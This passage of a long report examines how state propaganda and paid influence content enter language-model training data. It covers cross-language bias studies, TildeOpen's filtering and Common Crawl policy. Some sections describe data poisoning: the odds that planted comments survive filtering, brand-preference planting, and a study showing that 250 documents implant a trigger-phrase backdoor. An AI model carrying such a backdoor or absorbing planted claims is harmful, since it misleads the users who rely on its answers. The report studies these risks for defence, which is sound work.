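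For commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers across languages. If a model learned about Chinese politics partly from Chinese state media, its answers should favour the government more in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, translated so that they couldn't tell which was originally in Chinese. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent for other questions. When an AI model judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger gap. The figure was 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, and 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

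Questions from real users gave the same result. In a sample of political requests that Chinese speakers made to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, typically a school essay or a document for work. Some of that writing presumably ends up on the web, where later crawlers can copy it.

In the last of the six studies, researchers looked beyond China and asked four models about the leaders and institutions of 37 countries, in English and in each country's national language. Each country is home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers, so its media probably supply much of the models' training text about local politics in that language. The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers favoured the government compared with the English ones. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or the national-language answers were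 slightly more critical.

Those models are now old, but Messing, a co-author, has repeated the main tests on newer ones. Across 38 countries, he found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model he tested was still more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable in both languages, but China regulates what its developers' models can say, so training data may not be the main reason.

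Messing also reports that newer models recite state phrases much more often. I wouldn't read too much into the size of the increase.

According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models received an extra instruction to continue the text without comment. They could also write longer answers, which gave the software more chances to find a match.

### Other explanations

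Waight and colleagues write that no single piece of their evidence is decisive and that each could have a more innocent explanation, but that state control of the media best fits all six studies.

One rival explanation is that people writing in Chinese may be kinder to China whether or not they are following a script. The Llama experiment provides partial evidence against this, since scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics. Another explanation is that companies may tune their models less thoroughly in smaller languages. In the comparison across countries, the researchers also asked about the United States and China to check whether models were more positive in certain languages generally, and found that the pattern was specific to the home country.

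The correlation also can't separate what a government adds from what it removes. If newspapers can't criticise a president, a model's training data will contain less criticism of the president, even if no official writes an article.

In a smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that ordinary public health information influences models in a similar way to propaganda. Any institution that publishes a lot of consistent text in a language with few other sources can probably have this effect. The researchers believe that the influence of state media on models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

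### State media in 136 countries

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) took the simpler approach of counting domains. They compiled the web addresses of state media outlets, including public broadcasters such as the BBC, and extracted every matching page from the FineWeb corpus and its multilingual companion. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, came out in October 2026 and contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million without duplicates.

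By this method, state media supply only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. The corpora differ, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with 1.64 percent, but one would expect it to be lower if most state wording appears on other websites.

State media's share is much higher in languages with little text online. State outlets supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, and 58.5 percent of those come from outlets that the dataset labels as state-controlled. That label covers Chinese outlets but also Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster that has published in Uyghur for years. The Uyghur collection has only 166,000 pages, and a developer who removed all the state media would lose more than a sixth of them. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, state media supply more than 6 percent of the pages, all from broadcasters that the dataset classes as independent.

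In English, the share of state media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Part of the rise comes from the labels. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, and the US government's broadcasters had just been moved from "independent" to "controlled". With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. State media of all kinds make up only about 0.2 percent of the English pages.

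But Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise after 2024 mainly to independent publishers that told crawlers not to collect their content. These publishers had every right to do so, and many presumably wanted to stop AI companies from using their work for free. Their decisions still gave state-controlled outlets a larger share of the media in the corpus, although no government had done anything new.

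### Five tests for manipulation

Everyone who publishes an opinion hopes to influence someone, so manipulation has to mean something worse than trying to influence people. The main candidates for what sets it apart are intent, falsehood, volume, deception and the censorship of rivals.

Defining manipulation by intent has three problems, though it seems natural because data poisoning is deliberate by definition. The scripted Chinese articles date from 2012 to 2022, so nearly all of them are older than ChatGPT, and a test of intent would exclude the best-documented case of state influence on training data. It would also count every company that writes web pages in the hope that chatbots will recommend its products. And developers usually can't tell from a page why someone wrote it.

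A lot of propaganda is true, selective or impossible to check, so defining manipulation as falsehood would miss it, even though falsehood is probably what worries people most. Whether China's system reflects "people's democracy", for example, is a political judgement that no fact-checker could settle. That definition would also require someone to rule on what is true, and few people would want a government to do that.

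The volume of text from a source affects how much a model learns from it, but high volume doesn't make the source dishonest. A health ministry that publishes its vaccination schedule on hundreds of pages is doing its job. Still, a developer has good reason to look more closely at a publisher that supplies a large share of the training data.

Deception about the source is a more promising test. A commercial newspaper that prints a government script as its own reporting misleads readers about the source in a way that Xinhua, the official news agency, does not. Contracts, company records or the scripts themselves can reveal the government's role, and the test doesn't require deciding whether the article is true.

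Censorship may do the most damage, and developers can do the least about it, because they can filter out published articles but can't restore ones that editors were afraid to print. Waight and colleagues argue that governments such as China's both flood the web with their own text and remove what contradicts it.

The most workable definition probably combines the last two tests. A government manipulates a corpus when it changes what models can learn by hiding its role in a text or by suppressing competing texts. This is broader than data poisoning because the government need not have had models in mind, though evidence that it did would still matter in deciding on a punishment. The definition is hard to apply to three kinds of material.

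### Openly labelled state media

Readers of an article on Xinhua's website have no reason to think it is independent. Openly state-run media therefore don't count as manipulation if the test is deception.

However, the label may be lost in training. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," Stewart told Princeton SPIA, and a user who reads the message in a chatbot's answer has no sign of where it came from. This is a harm, but it seems wrong to blame Xinhua, since Xinhua put its name on the page and the name was lost in training. The developer is better placed to fix this, for example by keeping the outlet's name with the text during training.

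The censorship test gives a different result. WorldStateMedia includes both the BBC and Xinhua as state media, and both publish under their own names, but British newspapers can contradict the BBC, while the Chinese authorities remove much of what would contradict Xinhua. By the definition above, that removal is the manipulation, and deleting Xinhua's articles wouldn't undo it.

Adding competing accounts might help more. Li and colleagues tested this in retrieval, using four older models and questions about disputed territories. The models' answers varied less between languages when they could draw on state media from every country with a claim than when they had only one side's. The drawback was that the answers also agreed less often with Wikipedia.

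### Text copied by unwitting sites

The machinery manufacturer in the Chinese study presumably wasn't trying to influence anyone's politics. If its website repeats a government script, the government's role is hidden, but the company may not know the script existed. Under the definition, the original concealment is manipulation, but the company isn't guilty of anything.

The copied text and the website need separate treatment. Blocking the domain would punish the company and lose its harmless pages, while text matching could remove or reduce the copied passage. Researchers with a large archive of scripted articles are best able to spot the passage, since neither the company nor Common Crawl could be expected to recognise a scripted article.

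It is hard to say where this should stop. A student who learned an official phrase at school and uses it in a blog post may sincerely mean it, which makes the phrase partly her own. It might be reasonable to distinguish copying a passage from choosing similar words, but software can't reliably do that across 3.1 million documents. The 0.2 threshold is a sensible way to measure the problem, but it is rather crude for deciding whose writing to delete.

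### Content paid for by a friendly government

Israel's government has paid American firms for content aimed at chatbots. The evidence that it intended to influence them is stronger than any researchers have found for the Pravda network. Israel is a close ally of the United States, where many leading AI developers are based.

Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered as a foreign agent on 18 September 2025. US law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and to put a notice on the material they distribute. The $6 million contract ran through the advertising company Havas. Responsible Statecraft quoted a clause promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale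 later confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was trying to influence ChatGPT and Claude, and defended the work as transparent (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*).

The budget has since grown a lot. A filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, $31.5 million in total. It describes the money only as "digital advertising" for a campaign against antisemitism, so there is no way to tell how much pays for content meant for chatbots.

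One of the firm's websites, Allyvia, promotes military ties between the two countries. When Drop Site asked the chatbot Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Antipov (2026) reports in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира*, an article for the Russian technology site SecurityLab, that Common Crawl captured pages from the firm's ten sites 912 times between January and June 2026. That is far fewer than the 40,000 Pravda pages in the archive, but it means the material could be used in training.

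A second firm, Piro, created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like a think tank's but names no staff or authors. Piro's registration with the U.S. Department of Justice, *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), includes a $900,000 order for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". The order covers scripts, video production and distribution, and doesn't mention chatbots. But Piro advertises a service called AI Story Optimization, and Antipov cites a count of 124 Hanover reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, in nine days. Nearly all have titles that a user might type into a chatbot.

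One of them is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026). It opens with the point that no court has reached a verdict on the question. That seems to be accurate, and a lawyer for the Israeli government would choose the same opening. A filter for false claims should let it through.

Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* cites tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity used Hanover's material to answer neutral questions. Antipov describes another test in which ChatGPT found the reports but warned about the dispute over the site's funding. These tests concern retrieval, and nobody has shown that a model learned from Hanover's reports in training.

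Clock Tower X's work is clearly manipulation if the test is intent, but not if the test is censorship, because the Israeli government doesn't control the American press and the volume is small. Deception is harder to judge. Allyvia (2026) shows that Clock Tower X's pages carry a notice that the firm distributes them "on behalf of the State of Israel", though it is at the bottom, where few people look and where text-extraction software may well discard it. Hanover comes closer to deception. It presented itself as a research institute and, according to Antipov, added a section about its funding only after journalists had written about the site. "Manipulation" seems a fair word for its work before that disclosure.

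Many people would reach that verdict faster if the client were Russia. A definition based on conduct should apply equally to both clients, but the lists that developers are likely to use may not. The Global Disinformation Index's proposed exclusion list, for instance, covers sites run by hostile states, so by design it would not include Allyvia and Hanover. US law doesn't fill the gap, because it requires registration and a notice but doesn't forbid writing for chatbots.

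Developers do, however, have a public record of who paid, which they rarely get with covert operations. The Justice Department's website holds the contracts and copies of many of the pages. A developer could use these to label the sites in its corpus as material paid for by the Israeli government, without waiting for an intelligence agency to share information.

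## TildeOpen: a developer that filtered out Russian propaganda

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, used published lists of propaganda sites to filter the training data for TildeOpen, a model it released in September 2025. It then deleted Russian-language pages on entire subjects, regardless of who wrote them. Tilde has publicly described and defended both steps but hasn't tested how they affected the model.

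TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. A team of 12 built it, according to Tilde's own press release, *Latvian AI company Tilde enters the global AI race* (GlobeNewswire, 2025). Most models handle languages such as Latvian and Estonian badly because they learn mainly from English. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues present TildeOpen as a remedy in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). As far as they know, nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before.

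### Blocking known sites

Tilde used ready-made collections of web text instead of crawling the web itself. One of them was CulturaX, in which researchers found millions of documents with Chinese state wording. The team looked through the 300 most common web domains in each language and decided which to exclude. In *The LLM data dilemma*, an article for Tilde's website, Bergmanis recalls that this often came down to "judgment calls". Pornography was easy to exclude. Political content was harder, but Latvia's media regulator had published a list of banned pro-Russian sites, and those were also easy to exclude.

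The finished blocklist combines public lists with some that Tilde made itself, and it draws on two official sources. One is EU sanctions law, which since March 2022 has prohibited the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state media outlets. The other is the regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council. A press release from the Saeima (2022), Latvia's parliament, explains that the council may restrict access to websites that endanger national security. By August 2025 it had blocked 413 sites, according to European Pravda's *Latvia blocks ten more websites spreading Russian propaganda* (2025). (European Pravda is a Ukrainian news site and has nothing to do with the Pravda network.)

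Tilde's team of 12 could hardly have investigated hundreds of Russian websites on its own. The list let it rely on other state bodies, which inspect the sites and send the council their findings.

Blocklists can make many mistakes because they flag pages by address without checking the content. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 pages that search engines had returned for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Trained coders read each page to decide whether it supported the narrative. A blocklist merged from four public sources caught only 35 percent of the supporting pages, and 57 percent of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative.

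Most of the pages the merged list missed were on ordinary sites, such as news and government sites. One was a commentary arguing that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and backfire on Europe, published in the German daily taz, which no sensible blocklist would include. Blocking known domains would catch even less of the Chinese state wording, about 12 percent. But the merged list did better in Russian than in any other language, and Tilde used a different list, so it may have caught a larger share.

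### Removing whole subjects

After applying the blocklist, the team still found Russian pages full of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The search for more sites to block could have continued indefinitely, so the team instead sorted the Russian documents by subject using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method from 2003.

The method works because words about the same subject tend to appear together. The user chooses a number of topics, in this case 200, and the software looks for the 200 groups of words that best explain the documents, treating each document as a mixture of topics. One group might contain "goal" and "striker", another "missile" and "brigade". The software doesn't label the groups, so a person reads the most typical words in each and decides what it is about. Tilde then removed the documents in groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or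 LGBT subjects.

This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. Tilde ended up with 77.5 billion tokens of Russian (a token is a word or part of a word). If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained roughly four billion tokens, a little more than all the Macedonian text Tilde could find.

The topic groups depend only on vocabulary. An article celebrating a missile strike on Kharkiv and an article documenting its victims use many of the same words, so the filter probably deletes both. A blocklist keeps honest reporting on unlisted sites but also misses the propaganda there.

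### Why only Russian?

Bergmanis and colleagues justify the topic filter by citing Russian law. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison. A December 2022 law banned almost all public statements about LGBT rights that depart from the state's position. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so on these subjects it mostly reflects the one permitted view. They argue that the law, rather than a consensus among Russians, makes the text one-sided.

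This argument has merit because it doesn't require Tilde to judge which claims are true, and it treats censorship as a form of manipulation. Tilde can't supply the articles missing because of censorship, but it can delete the one-sided ones that remain and let the model learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or English pages.

A lot of Russian text comes from people the Russian state would like to silence. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, publishes from Riga. Memorial, the human rights group that Russian courts ordered to close in 2021, spent decades documenting Stalin's victims, and its pages would fall under "history". Millions of Russian speakers in Latvia, Ukraine and elsewhere also live beyond the reach of Russian law. A topic filter treats what these people write the same as a Kremlin columnist's work, so on the topics it covers, it also removes writing that Russian censors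 want to suppress.

Of the 248 Russian pages in SWARM, 36 percent supported the pro-Kremlin narrative in question. That was the highest share of the nine languages, compared with 15 percent for Ukrainian, so Tilde had reason to worry about Russian in particular. But the other 64 percent did not support the narrative, even though about half of the searches used propaganda wording. The pages came from search engines in January 2024, and some were off the subject, so the share in Tilde's corpus could be quite different. The filter still probably deleted a lot of text that wasn't propaganda.

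The argument also justifies more filtering than Tilde did. Bergmanis and colleagues say that the other languages in the corpus come from places where people can express a range of views, but those languages include Turkish and Serbian. Turkish journalists might dispute that description of Turkey. Bergmanis wrote that pro-Russian Serbian media had been a bigger challenge than the banned Russian sites, because the EU hadn't banned any of them, although many ran rumours with fake photos. Tilde's blocklists may have caught some of these outlets, but it applied the topic filter only to Russian.

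Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that such strict filtering risks losing social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums where Russians talk among themselves.

### Judging each page

A developer could avoid much of this by checking whether each page endorses a propaganda claim, whatever its address or subject. The topic filter could first pick out pages, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) could then check only those.

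Filtering training data need not take much computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on keeping hazardous knowledge out of models, describes a filter that searches every document for terms on a blocklist and sends those with two or more to a small classifier. In total, this used about 0.83 percent of the computing that went into training the model.

That classifier had an easier task because it only had to recognise a subject. Identifying propaganda requires judging what the writer endorses, and software tends to misclassify text that discusses a claim as text that agrees with it. The best model in SWARM's main test, GPT-5.4, found 69 percent of the supporting pages, but about a quarter of the pages it flagged were false positives. Small classifiers trained by Tonneau and colleagues did much worse, mainly because they had few training examples. OpenAI has since released stronger models,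 but part of the difficulty is that the judgement is hard even for people. Two trained coders disagreed on 16 percent of the pages they both read, and those pages needed a third opinion.

A group of Ukrainian volunteers tried the page-by-page approach anyway. Their model, Lapa, is Google's Gemma 3 trained further on 35 billion tokens of additional text. Project leader Yuriy Paniv describes how they built the filter in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*. They started with propaganda claims that fact-checkers had matched with rebuttals, and used other AI models to generate more pairs. From these they developed a classifier that scores how true or false a text is, ran it on the additional text and removed what it identified as propaganda. They also used the rebuttals to teach Lapa to answer questions about such claims. They could not filter the trillions of tokens that Google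 had already used to train Gemma 3.

Paniv says their tests confirmed that Lapa deals well with disinformation, but an outside audit produced less favourable results. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested Gemma 3 and three models built on it, including Lapa. Each model was asked to divide 100 percent between two opposing positions on each of ten subjects, such as whether Ukraine's government is a "Nazi regime". On analytical questions in Russian, Gemma gave the factual position an average of 70 percent, while Saiga, a version tuned for Russian speakers, gave it 78 percent and Lapa gave it 50.5 percent. Lapa favoured the Russian government's position on six of the ten subjects.

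Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Lapa's training data contained too little political argument, especially in Russian. They don't discuss Lapa's propaganda filter, but it could be part of the reason. On the "Nazi regime" question, Saiga's output called the Russian claims propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as respectable historical arguments. Perhaps a model has to be trained on a fair amount of propaganda, and on rebuttals of it, before it can recognise it.

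This is only a guess, and percentages like these are unreliable. In one answer, Gemma rated the evidence stronger for one side but assigned 65 percent to the other. Still, the possibility matters for TildeOpen because its topic filter removed rebuttals along with the claims they rebut.

### An untested filter

Nobody knows whether the filtering helped. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test TildeOpen for political bias and that it may still sometimes produce Russian propaganda. The existing tests, they explain, were mostly in English and about American concerns, and a machine-translated question about racial stereotypes in the United States would measure very little in Latvia.

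That was a fair excuse when they wrote it, but three months later the Institute of the Estonian Language published its propaganda test, which isn't limited to English. Running that test on the released version of TildeOpen would be difficult because, as Tilde notes on the download page, the model isn't yet adapted to follow instructions. Someone would have to tune it first, and the tuning would affect its answers.

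A cleaner test would compare two small models, one trained with the deleted documents and one without. Graf and colleagues ran a similar comparison with planted praise for brands. Tilde says it couldn't afford such comparisons at full size, which is understandable because the one full run took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Small models would need far less. They wouldn't establish how the full model behaves, but they might show whether the topic filter helps at all.

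For now, Tilde mostly plans to use the model for translation, and the company added it to its translation service in February 2026. Translation rarely involves stating who started a war, but it does require the Russian words for "mobilisation" and "shelling", and the topic filter removed many of the pages where those words appear.

### Whose decision was it?

Bergmanis and colleagues write that complying with the official restrictions is "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". This is doubtful, because EU law bans the broadcast and distribution of certain outlets, and whether that ban applies to training data is unsettled. They also say that the Latvian council's decisions bind the whole EU, but the power that the Saeima described in 2022 covers access to websites in Latvia. That power seems unlikely to cover copies of pages in research datasets on a supercomputer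 in Finland, where Tilde trained the model.

The paper lists the Pravda network among the domains sanctioned under EU law, but the EU sanctioned the network's operator in July 2025, and Tilde says on its website that training began in March. If Tilde blocked those sites at the start, it was probably relying on the French government's published list or a similar source, which was sensible but voluntary. No law required Tilde to delete Russian pages about history either.

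Whether the law required Tilde to use the list affects who has to answer for mistakes. Dennis Thompson accepted that compulsion can excuse an official who contributes to a bad outcome. If the law had forced Tilde to use the list, complaints about wrongly excluded sites would belong with the council, but if Tilde chose to use it, Tilde should be able to defend what it excluded. The council decided what people in Latvia could open in a browser during a nearby war, and had no reason to think about what a language model should learn. Tilde made the decision about the model but says it had no choice, so nobody has accepted responsibility for the effect on the corpus.

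Some of the entries are debatable. RBC-Ukraine's *Latvia blocked number of websites for spreading Russian propaganda* lists nine blocked sites, including the official site of the upper house of Russia's parliament. Its speeches are no doubt full of propaganda, but they are openly official, and a model trained without them will be worse at explaining what Russian politicians have said. BB.LV's *NEPLP found another 12 Russian websites with propaganda* (2025) reports the blocking of banki.ru, which people mainly use to compare loans and bank accounts. BB.LV's *Access to Two More Websites with Pro-Russian Content Closed in Latvia* (2026) reports the blocking of two addresses belonging to Telesur, a Latin American broadcaster based in Venezuela. The council added banki.ru and Telesur too late to affect TildeOpen, but the next developer to download the list will get them.

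Latvian courts can review the council's decisions, although they give it wide discretion. In 2022 the council banned 18 television channels owned by the Russian company Gazprom-Media, none of which carried news. Bondarev (2026), in *Supreme Court confirms broad powers of media regulator*, reports that the Supreme Court found a lower court had interpreted the council's powers too narrowly, and sent the case back. The council is also still in court over its decision to cancel the licence of TV Rain, an independent Russian channel that had moved to Latvia. Both cases concern television. If a website owner won a similar case, the council could unblock the site in a day, but Tilde would have to retrain the model to include its text.

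Tilde may still have been right to use the list, since the council knows far more about Russian websites than a small company does and publishes its decisions. But Tilde could have described using the list as a choice, recorded which version it used, checked a sample of the entries, and given excluded publishers a way to complain.

Being clear about this matters more because public money paid for much of the work. Tilde won an EU-funded competition and received free time on the supercomputer, and Latvia's recovery plan covered part of the cost. Research Latvia's *World-Class AI Model for European Languages Developed in Latvia* (2025) even says that the European Commission commissioned the model. There is no sign that any official told Tilde what to filter. Still, when governments help pay for a model and also supply the list of sites it shouldn't learn from, people will reasonably ask how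 independent the developer was, and hearing that it had no choice would do very little to reassure them.

### What larger companies disclose

Despite these faults, Tilde explained what it did, so outsiders can argue with it. Larger companies have explained much less. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google released new models in late 2025 with only very brief descriptions of the training data, and that Mistral fell equally short of what the EU asks for. The Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores Mistral zero for disclosing how it crawls the web for training data.

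Since then, OpenAI has begun to publish the summaries that the EU's AI Act requires, including its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). These are unlikely to settle the matter, because the official form wasn't designed to. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries exist mainly to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies must describe how they remove illegal content and may add further information. Most propaganda is legal, so a company can complete the form without mentioning it.

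Outsiders can check training data for propaganda when the developer publishes it. In a personal blog post, *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports searching for Pravda pages in Nemotron, a training dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The part labelled high-quality contained 30 Pravda pages per million documents, compared with two per million in the part labelled low-quality. This is one person's count and deserves some caution, but it suggests that filters for good writing don't keep Pravda pages out and may even favour them.

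Companies have some reasons to keep quiet about their filtering. A published blocklist would show propagandists which addresses to abandon, and every outlet on it could complain of political bias. Tilde has less to fear from disclosure because its home market is Latvia, where protection against Russian disinformation helps to sell a model. Tilde advertises those safeguards in the headline of its press release, and in its launch announcement its chief executive recommends TildeOpen to the state administration and local governments.

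Buyers elsewhere may not care as much. Desmarais (2026) reports in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* that all four Mistral models in the Estonian test scored below 40 percent. Earlier that year, the French government had agreed to bring Mistral's technology into its armed forces, and the company also has contracts with Airbus and the government of Luxembourg. These buyers may not have known about the problem when they signed, so their next contracts will be better evidence of how much they care.

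According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Mistral replied that the test covered its "raw" models and that its own work product has extra layers that block questionable sources. Those layers may well protect people who use the product. But the same article notes that many government and security bodies can't send confidential data to a commercial cloud service, so they use open models they can run themselves. A downloaded raw model doesn't include Mistral's extra layers, so these buyers depend most on the developer's filtering before training. A defence ministry is in a good position to ask for a description of the filters before it signs a contract.

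## Common Crawl, Wikipedia and comment sections as points of entry

Tilde could only filter text that other people had already published and copied. Websites and archives handle that text before any developer does, so they can do part of the work of keeping propaganda out. A blogger can moderate comments, Wikipedia's editors can reject a bad source, and Common Crawl could tell its users which sites a government runs. But none of them gains much by protecting someone else's model, and the developer can probably filter comments with less effort.

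### The odds for a planted comment

Blocklists exclude whole sites, so they can't catch propaganda in the comments under an article on a respectable site. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on the web would end up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities, each of which depends mainly on a different party.

The site owner decides whether strangers can add text to a page. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. The comment then has to survive copying, which depends on the crawler and on the software that strips out menus and other clutter. In a simulation, 71.9 percent of comments came through. Finally, the page has to pass the developer's filters, and only 5.5 percent did. (The rules on length, repetition and the like let through 28.8 percent of pages, the English-language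 filter 40.4 percent of those, and the quality filter 47.1 percent of the remainder.)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13 percent, or roughly one page in 740. The figure is low mainly because so many pages don't accept comments. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a 4 percent chance of reaching the corpus.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3. However, the comparison assumes that somebody comments on every page that allows it.

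The estimate may be too high, because the team posted nothing on real websites and couldn't see which sites block spam. It also rests on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. But the filters the team tested stopped planted comments hardly more often than genuine ones, 7.2 percent of which got through.

The three probabilities multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total. Any one of the parties could therefore solve most of the problem alone, and each can fairly say that either of the other two could have done so.

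### How much planted text it takes

A propagandist needs planted text to reach the corpus and its effect to survive tuning. In the same team's experiment with brand preferences, the planted text shifted models of every size by a similar amount before tuning, but larger models kept less of the shift afterwards. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of it, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15 percent.

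The effect also depended on the format of the planted text. Some passages had labels marking a question and an answer, while others read like ordinary prose. The prose passages most resemble real comments, and tuning completely removed their effect in the largest model. This result is encouraging, but the test measured which brand the model gave a higher probability in a sentence, not how it would answer a customer.

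Some developers clean web pages by having a language model rewrite them before training, but this was less effective. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated commands but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The rewriting model is supposed to keep a page's meaning, including any propaganda.

The best-known figure in this debate, much smaller than any of these percentages, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden fault that in this case would make a model produce gibberish whenever a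 particular trigger phrase appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. Its success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of it, but the extra text did not make the backdoor less effective.

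The Pravda network's pages are a tiny fraction of Common Crawl, but that would be little comfort if propaganda worked the way backdoors do. A backdoor's trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other page trains the model to respond to it differently. By contrast, millions of pages discuss who started the war in Ukraine, and most of them contradict the Russian government. A propagandist also needs to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone types the phrase.

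Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range of faults and leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related test, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

Still, the brand experiment gives some reason to think that quantity matters for simple preferences too. At a planted share of 0.01 percent, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 tokens of praise for the favoured brand. The largest, at 0.001 percent, was trained on about 520,000. Measured before tuning, their preferences had shifted by 9.5 and 11.2 points respectively, although the largest model's corpus was 20 times the size.

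Few other pages in the corpus probably compared Citroen with Renault, so the topic resembled a data void. Neither team tested a claim that much of the corpus contradicts. Planting such a claim might take far more pages.

### Should Common Crawl filter propaganda?

Common Crawl's removal policy mostly covers site owners who want to opt out, and it does not address propaganda sites. Common Crawl promises to honour legitimate opt-out requests, recommends robots.txt to publishers, processes legal demands as they arrive, and keeps a public Opt-Out Registry of sites that have asked not to be crawled.

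The policy may make the mixture worse. The registry includes the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times, according to Press Gazette. In 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the Associated Press, the New York Times and Fox, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' work and remove what it already had. According to Search Engine Land, the group complained that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying and later blamed technical costs and delays for not finishing.

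Common Crawl had answered similar accusations before. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* quotes Common Crawl as saying that nobody there had ever called the work "instantaneous or complete", since a small team manages many petabytes of data. The publishers have a reasonable grievance if they were misled, but meeting their demands would probably increase the shift towards state-controlled outlets that Li and colleagues found.

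Common Crawl could drop known propaganda sites from future crawls. That single decision would protect every small developer that uses the archive and has nobody to maintain a blocklist. The archive would not lose its completeness as a record of the web, because Common Crawl already visits only a small part of the more than one trillion addresses it knows about.

The main argument against filtering is that researchers need the propaganda in order to study it. In its evidence to a British government consultation on copyright, Common Crawl lists monitoring misinformation among the uses of its data, and the best studies of this problem have used it that way. DFRLab could count Pravda pages only because the archive had kept them. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state wording in a corpus built from the same archive. If Common Crawl had filtered its collection, outsiders would know much less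 about the problem, and large AI companies could still have copied the same sites with their own crawlers.

Filtering would also give Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, a great deal of power over people who have nothing to do with AI. More than 10,000 research papers cite its datasets. A historian of the war in Ukraine might need the Pravda pages more than the BBC's archive, and nobody can copy a site after it disappears. If Common Crawl agreed to leave out Russian propaganda, every government with its own list of sites to exclude would presumably ask for the same.

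Labels would avoid most of this. Common Crawl says it can't edit its archive files after publication, but it could publish a separate list of suspect domains alongside them and correct the list as needed. The Opt-Out Registry is already similar. For each domain, the list could name the organisation that identified it, so that a developer could apply VIGINUM's findings and ignore somebody else's. Common Crawl wouldn't have to judge any site itself, and researchers would still have the pages. Provenance standards could give the labels a format that every developer's software can read.

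This would be cheap, and there seems to be no strong objection to it. But it would help only if developers used the labels, and a list of domains can't catch a comment on a good site or a government script on a machinery manufacturer's page.

### How Wikipedia's editors judge sources

Wikipedia's volunteers make the judgements that Common Crawl avoids. Their decisions reach AI models because developers give the site far more weight than its size alone would. It made up about 3 percent of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, and developers often build quality filters that favour pages resembling Wikipedia's.

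A Wikipedia editor who distrusts a source can start a discussion on a public noticeboard. If the editors who take part broadly agree, the source gets a rating, which can range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". Editors should generally not cite a deprecated source for facts, although the software still lets them add it. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page distinguishes this from blacklisting, which editors mostly reserve for spam. The software rejects any edit that adds a link to a blacklisted site and shows an error message.

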